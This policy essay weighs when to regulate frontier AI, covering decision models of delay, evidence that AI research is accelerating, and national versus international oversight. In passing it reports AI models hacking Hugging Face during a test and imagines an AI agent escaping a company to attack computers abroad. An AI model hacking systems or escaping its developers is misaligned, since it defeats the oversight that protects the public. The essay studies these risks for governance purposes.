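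Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 30 in each period. Adopting it for one period has an expected value of 10 − 12 = −2, so a sensible planner who could never learn whether it is harmful would reject it. But if full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner can then withdraw it if it is, the second period has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The total is 4, so it makes sense to accept an expected loss in the first period to find out.

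This depends on being able to reverse adoption. If adoption were permanent, the second period would also have an expected value of −2, and full adoption would be a mistake. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a pessimistic planner may still want a limited trial.

Gans's argument is strongest for effects on society. A laboratory test can't show how a chatbot will change schools over ten years, because teachers and students will adapt to it. Gans accepts that testing before sale works well for medicines and building materials. In an article for a wider audience, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he proposed running small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of pausing development.

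Neither model fully fits the dangers that most worry supporters of frontier regulation. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer could have adopted them, so even learning from laboratory tests can cause harm. And no government would give criminals unrestricted access to a model to find out how well it helps them make a weapon.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider both learning that comes with time and learning that comes from use. They find that a cap on how fast developers may scale up a technology, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. This result gives some theoretical support for the SAFE AI Act draft's proposal to let CAISI set limits on pace, provided officials keep adjusting them.

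### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let *p* be the chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous, and *q* the chance that a dangerous one causes a disaster while the government waits. Let *L* be the loss from that disaster, and *C* the cost of early rules if the AI proves safe, including any benefits they delay.

Assume that early rules would prevent the disaster, ignore what they cost if the AI is dangerous, and suppose the government will know the truth by the end of the wait. Waiting is then better when

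*p* × *q* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

With *p* = 0.1, *C* = 10 and *L* = 1,000, the expected cost of waiting is 100*q* and the expected cost of early rules is 9. Waiting is the better choice only if *q* is below 9 percent. If early rules would prevent only half the harm, they save 50*q* instead of 100*q*, and the limit on *q* doubles to 18 percent.

| Chance of disaster during the wait, if AI is dangerous | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of rules that prevent all the harm | Expected cost of rules that prevent half |
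|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 12% | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| 20% | 20 | 9 | 19 |

At 12 percent, the decision depends on whether the rules work, so the dispute over testing methods matters a great deal. A government that can't yet write an effective standard has a better reason to wait.

The calculation assumes that the government will learn the truth, which favors waiting. Suppose the government has only an even chance of learning it, and adopts the same rules anyway if it doesn't. Waiting then saves an expected 4.5 instead of 9, and the limit falls to 4.5 percent if the rules are fully effective.

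This also makes disclosure laws more attractive. If such a law cost 1 and raised the chance of settling the question from 50 to 80 percent, the expected saving from waiting would rise by 2.7, so the law would be worth having even if it prevented no harm directly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar point about companies, which can spend a limited amount on a trial instead of waiting passively or committing fully.

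### How fast AI is improving

The risk of waiting depends partly on how much AI changes in the meantime. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

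That estimate is quite uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, Anthropic's version of an index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9. Other analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

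It is harder to say whether the acceleration will continue. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if each gain in speed produced further gains, a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. That condition is doubtful, since METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

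By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI was automating some parts of the research, but Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. By late November, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

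Both reports could be right, because they cover different companies, and one company may use AI in its research more effectively than another. METR's access and independence make its assessment more credible than a company's report on itself, but outsiders cannot fully check the result because of Anthropic's redactions. It seems reasonable to plan for some acceleration while treating the factor of two as provisional.

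There is also evidence that AI still does badly at a lot of ordinary research work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to see whether they could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that they could not yet do so. The same newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning more than 90 percent of their runs at its basic level.

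Governments may struggle to see this kind of change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who saw only released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models made that reading much less plausible. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A government that waits without access to internal models may therefore learn less each month while AI changes faster.

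The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate exercise in which waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Acting early is worth more when learning is slow and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

### How long laws take

At METR's central estimate, Anthropic's models would improve as much during the SAFE draft's 18-month delay as they would have in three years at the earlier rate. At the lower figure of 1.4 times the earlier rate, they would improve as much as they would have in about two years.

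Passing a law takes time too. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposal into the AI Act, and the Commission had to wait another two before it could enforce the rules on models. But China's rules for generative AI took effect about four months after the draft, and California enacted SB 53 less than three months after Wiener expanded it. Narrow laws that need few new institutions seem to be the quickest to pass.

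Such delays change the choice in the worked example. If Congress passed the SAFE draft today, its main protections would start in 18 months. If Congress waited a year, they would start in 30 months. Neither choice would prevent a disaster in the first 18 months, so *q* should be the chance that the disaster happens in the following 12. If dangerous AI had a 1 percent chance of causing the disaster in any month, *q* would be about 9.5 percent, just above the limit for waiting. At 2 percent a month, *q* would be about 15 percent.

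The draft's emergency power, by contrast, would begin almost immediately. Congress could improve protection in the first 18 months by passing that power now, even if agreeing on the standards took longer.

### Which inputs people dispute

Evidence about pace bears mostly on *q*, how soon harm might come, and much less on *p*, whether the technology is dangerous at all. METR separates the two in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who thinks AI is fundamentally controllable can accept METR's whole assessment and still prefer to wait.

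The disagreement over *p* can easily matter more than everything else. Lowering *p* from 10 percent to 1 percent in the worked example raises the limit on *q* from 9 percent to 99 percent, so waiting would almost always be the better choice. Dividing *L* by ten instead raises the limit to 90 percent. No experiment can yet determine *p* or *L*, and people's estimates of them differ by far more than a factor of ten.

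Faster progress also raises *C*, because rules that delay a more useful technology forgo more of its benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman's result shows that faster progress doesn't necessarily favour waiting to regulate. It is a reason for more caution if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology, and for less if the damage is small. Two sensible people who disagree about the possible damage can therefore draw opposite conclusions from METR's figure.

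They may also disagree about what anyone would do with extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a planner who can slow AI down but doesn't know how productive safety research will be. A pause makes later models safer if researchers use it well, but otherwise the public waits longer for the benefits and faces much the same danger afterwards. The same question applies to a government that postpones its rules to study AI, because months spent waiting for companies to volunteer information are worth less than months spent testing their models.

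The burden of early rules is the easiest input to investigate. It varies widely between rules, though people often argue as if it didn't. An incident report takes some staff time, while a refused licence can keep a product off the market for years. The US government's interventions over OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June each lasted less than three weeks. These suggest that a short safety review needn't sacrifice much of AI's benefit, but they were single episodes, and repeated reviews or an uncertain approval process could be far more burdensome.

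## Whether national or international bodies should come first

A national law binds only developers within that country's reach, but a model trained abroad can cause the same disaster. In the terms of the worked example, rules that leave out foreign developers prevent only part of the harm, so they justify less cost. This is one reason some people also want international oversight.

Proposals differ on whether national or international bodies should come first. In some, countries build national regimes and then link them. Others begin with an international scientific body that makes no rules. In a third group, governments agree on limits before companies develop AI much further.

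### Joining up national regimes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how national regimes could grow into an International AI Agency. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. The AI agency would set common standards, check that developers follow them, and help poorer countries get access to AI.

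He expects governments to want this for their own reasons. A country with strict rules will worry about others undercutting it, and companies will not want to give a dozen regulators the same information in different formats. He lays out five phases, most of them without dates.

| Phase | What Belfield expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the first tests | National safety institutes evaluate the GPT-5 generation of models during 2025 | Largely done, but companies can refuse |
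| 2. Link the institutes | Institutes share data and test models together | Partly done |
| 3. Agree on safeguards | Governments settle common danger thresholds at AI summits | Not done |
| 4. Monitor compliance | Outsiders compare companies' conduct with their promises and try out remote monitoring of chips | Some national and voluntary reporting, but no international agency |
| 5. Inspect data centres | Auditors visit the largest clusters of chips | No international inspections |

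The first phase has gone well. Besides the British tests, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The second phase is less secure. The institutes' international network first met in November 2024 and has run joint tests, but a government can easily interrupt the sharing, as the White House showed in September 2026 when it asked to see American models before Britain did.

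Governments stalled at the third phase. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they said they would identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. That summit took place in February 2025 without agreed thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign its declaration. The G7 countries have a voluntary framework under which companies report on their safety practices, and they updated it in May 2026. But Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the G7 summit a month later did not mention it.

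Technical staff mostly took the steps they could take by themselves, but governments did not take the steps that required them to bind themselves. When Belfield wrote, American developers had a legal duty to report large training runs. Trump ended that duty four months later, which removed one of the national regimes the agency was supposed to link.

ControlAI would strengthen the national stage by turning the safety institutes into licensing regulators, which would then have legal powers to coordinate.

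Belfield proposes using access to advanced chips as an incentive for countries to take part. Under what he calls a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. He thinks this could work because a few companies, all in the United States or allied countries, control much of the supply chain, and because chips become outdated too quickly to stockpile for long. A registry could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Officials could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

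The same incentive makes it hard to include China, the target of the existing chip controls. Belfield sees the advantage of a forum with every leading country, but he thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could still stop its members from undercutting one another, but it would do little to reassure an American official who worries mainly about a Chinese laboratory.

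In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive design. Their International AI Organisation would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, much as the UN's civil aviation body audits how well governments oversee their airlines. This fits the national-first order better than a body modelled on the IAEA, because it depends on each country already having a competent regulator, though most countries do not have one for frontier AI.

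### Starting with science

The usual model for an international scientific body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988. Its scientists assess published research and do not recommend particular policies. Governments approve the summary of each major report line by line, which lets them soften it but also makes it awkward to reject the findings later.

The climate panel's first report, in 1990, helped bring about a 1992 UN treaty that set no binding cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it, and global emissions kept rising. Agreement on the science helped bring governments to negotiate, but cutting emissions remained expensive.

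Tony Oweke is more hopeful about the model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that scientific bodies on climate and biodiversity have helped bring about collective action when they balanced political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that such bodies decline when they lose that balance.

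The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members, including two each from the United States and China, serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. The members control their own text, so governments do not have to approve the findings line by line, but this also makes it easier for governments to disown the findings.

The panel published its first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its members agreed that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They could not yet say how much AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, and they found little evidence on whether existing governance measures work. That lack of evidence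 matters for deciding which steps should come first, and the panel plans a separate brief on the subject.

The panel's mandate requires its reports to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the formula the climate panel uses. The co-chairs declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI, so a government that fears a rival's military use of AI will learn nothing about it from the panel.

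The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, does similar work. Its second full edition appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, according to PR Newswire (2026). Agreement between the report and the UN panel is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the panel cites the report and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

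Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with no frontier developer has good reason to care more about getting the technology than about restraining companies it cannot regulate.

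The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs and no commitments. The co-chairs saw convergence on AI's promise for development and on the gap between countries that can build it and those that cannot, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But they also noted that governments still differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance. The next session, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, will be harder for its co-chairs. They must hold talks among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains, in time for a wider UN review in September 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any session after the one in New York.

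Annual reports may also be too slow. The panel cites a study that found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel has started to publish shorter briefs between reports, which should help.

### How the ozone treaties moved from study to limits

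The ozone treaties are a better precedent for people who want science first and binding rules soon afterwards. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and exchange information about chemicals that might be thinning the ozone layer. It did not require anyone to stop making them. In September 1987 they agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and then halve it by the end of the century.

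The negotiators at Vienna had planned this second stage. They could not agree on limits in 1985, so they passed a resolution asking the UN's environment programme to organise further talks and, if possible, a conference in 1987 to adopt a protocol. Because the resolution set a target date, nobody had to make a separate case for starting negotiations, though success was not guaranteed.

British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months after the Vienna meeting, which made the problem feel urgent. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had proved what caused the hole. They accepted limits based on a plausible theory and worrying measurements, and the strongest confirmation came later.

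The protocol also made later steps easier. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a chemical company gained less by moving abroad. Members could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, and the change bound every member without further ratification. Members used this and other procedures to move from halving CFCs to eliminating them, and richer countries had eliminated them for most uses by 1996.

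Even for CFCs, national rules came before the treaty. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, and American manufacturers later had reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors. National law can therefore give companies a reason to lobby for a treaty.

Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, and Belfield's chip agreement would copy the trade restrictions on CFCs. But chemical companies could sell other coolants, and switching to them did not put a country at a military disadvantage. Frontier AI has no equally useful replacement, so countries and companies would give up far more by limiting it.

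### Agreeing on limits before going further

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and three co-authors, proposes that nobody build superintelligence for 20 years. Its plan has three phases: safety, stability and flourishing. In the first, countries would immediately adopt much the same bans and training licences as ControlAI wants its regulator to enforce. In the second, a treaty would create a joint laboratory for AI research and an international commission to set limits on computing power. People would wait until the third phase to try to build much more powerful AI that they know how to control.

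The plan starts with national law, so it is closer to Belfield's than its aim suggests. The main difference is that under the plan, national governments would stop the most dangerous research in the first phase, whereas Belfield wants an agency that promotes frontier AI while making it safer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic, wants the treaty itself to halt the development of superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, so the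 ban would cover any new model trained with more than about a twentieth of that compute. People could keep using existing models.

Much of the draft deals with verification, on the assumption that the two countries will not trust each other. Countries would locate their AI chips and gather them into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor how companies used them. This requirement would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of exactly that size would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, so anyone trying to evade the rules with an exempt cluster could make little progress.

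Because better training methods would gradually undermine any limit on computing power, the draft also bans research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is its hardest provision to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect a researcher working out a better training method on a whiteboard. MIRI's researchers would rely on several kinds of evidence to check compliance with the ban. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

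For people who think the next few generations of AI could kill everyone, the draft is proportionate to the danger, but it demands far more than anything the US or Chinese government has discussed. If governments treated it as a necessary first step, they would delay easier measures while waiting for the least likely one. *A Narrow Path* avoids this by asking each country to start with domestic measures.

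### What nuclear inspectors check, and what they do not

All these plans borrow from the IAEA, whose inspectors check in most countries that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They compare a country's records with what they find on site, and use cameras, seals and samples to detect anything missing. If they find a breach, they cannot punish anyone, but the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act.

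The IAEA's inspection powers took decades to build up. The agency opened in 1957, and its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspection of all their nuclear material, but the model agreement for those inspections came only in the early 1970s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly on a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access to places a country has not declared, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

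Belfield finds this history encouraging because a weak agency became a widely respected one with 178 member states. It is less encouraging for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, because the protocol meant to catch secret programmes came forty years after the agency's founding, and only after a serious failure prompted the change.

The history better supports putting national regimes first. Under the model agreement of the 1970s, each country must run its own system for tracking nuclear material, and international inspectors check that system. They would have far too much work if they had to build every record themselves. Inspectors of AI would likewise need someone to have registered the chips and recorded the large training runs.

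Belfield answers three common objections to the comparison. The first is that governments don't agree about the danger of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons. He replies that tests of frontier models will produce the evidence. That was a reasonable hope in 2024, but governments still disagree even though the tests have since produced plenty of evidence. The second objection is that AI is only software. He points out that training it takes enormous physical facilities, and he expected the largest by 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, because most assessments credit it with getting its inspections widely accepted.

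Belfield's reply about facilities is convincing for training, but the comparison fails in other respects. Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by measuring what is missing, but nothing is missing after a thief copies a model's weights. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, whereas the chips that can train a dangerous model can also be used to answer customers' questions. Belfield also assumes that capability will keep depending on huge training runs, and accepts that his plans would make much less sense if better algorithms changed that.

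Another, less discussed difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, including the United States and China, from mandatory inspections. These countries accept inspection only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same exemptions could require inspections in nearly every country except the United States and China, the two that matter most. To be useful, it would need from the start the kind of access that the nuclear powers have never granted.

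Belfield also describes the IAEA as checking whether power plants are safe, but the agency's safety standards are mostly advisory, and its experts review a plant's safety when a government invites them. Its intrusive inspections are meant to detect missing nuclear material. An AI agency could use similar inspections to check how many chips a company has and roughly how it uses them. If governments also wanted it to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, they would be giving it a job that the IAEA does not do for reactors.

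### Whether a country can afford to go first

A government can pass a law much faster than 160 governments can negotiate a treaty. California passed SB 53 within months, while the Dialogue's co-chairs have until 2027 to agree on which subjects matter. A national regulator can also fine a company, which no UN body can do.

The usual objection to starting with national bodies is that a country that restrains its own developers lets its rivals take the lead. Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to limit AI development. If both do, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one does, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Whatever the other does, each country gains more by not limiting development, so neither limits it and each gains 1 instead of 3.

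Inspection can change this. Suppose the two countries agree to limits, and inspectors have a chance *d* of detecting cheating early enough for the other country to catch up, after which both race and each gains 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*d* on average, against 3 for keeping the agreement, so a country gains by cheating only if *d* is below one third. If a secret lead were worth 10, inspectors would need a chance of more than 78 percent of detecting cheating in time. People who think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage therefore need much better verification than people who expect a modest one. MIRI's researchers think nobody could control a superintelligence, in which case winning the race is worth nothing. That belief would remove part of the incentive to cheat, but only if both governments were persuaded of it.

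The strength of the race argument also depends on the rule. A requirement to report incidents within 72 hours adds almost no burden for a frontier developer, so it hardly affects who leads, whereas a ban on training larger models would affect it a great deal. The argument therefore works mainly against strict limits, though some politicians cite China against every kind of national rule. The Trump administration took Anthropic's best models off the market in June, despite the race, when it thought the danger justified it.

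The United States has limited its involvement at the UN. The White House adviser it sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and economic growth. Its own project, according to Tanner and colleagues, is Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

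China presents itself as the champion of international cooperation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Experts at a Brookings discussion that month noted that no Western country had joined and that the project offered few clear commitments. They disagreed about whether Chinese officials take catastrophic risk seriously yet. At the White House in September, President Xi Jinping called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

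The two governments have nonetheless agreed on more with each other than the UN process has produced. After the September summit, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed this. Berkowitz points out that they did not explain what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

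Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He insisted that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

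These are small steps, and nobody can verify the military one. But they show that two rivals can agree on a specific danger even while they compete, and they cover military uses, which the UN panel is not allowed to discuss. The chip restrictions help Belfield's plan by preserving American leverage for now, but they also hurt it by giving China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they may legally buy, as China tries to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

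### Signs that an order is working

National regimes are becoming integrated if one regulator starts to rely on another's work. The clearest signs would be two governments writing the same test or danger threshold into law, or the European AI Office accepting a British evaluation in place of its own. If each country still runs separate tests under separate definitions in two years, Belfield's third phase will have failed and the later phases will lack the foundation they need.

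The science-first order can be tested in May and September 2027. The UN panel will have made a difference if governments cite its findings, name specific risks as shared priorities, and set a date for negotiating what to do about them, as they did at Vienna. Another statement about closing the gap between rich and poor countries might be worthwhile, but it would not show that shared evidence leads to limits.

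The incident channel is the first test for an agreement between rivals. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they could define which incidents each side must report. If an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, and officials used the channel within hours, both governments would have some reason to trust a larger agreement. A useful next step would be for each government to declare its largest data centres and let the other check one by satellite or by measuring its power use. Neither would have to slow its AI development to do this, so a refusal would suggest that a treaty banning large training runs is far off.
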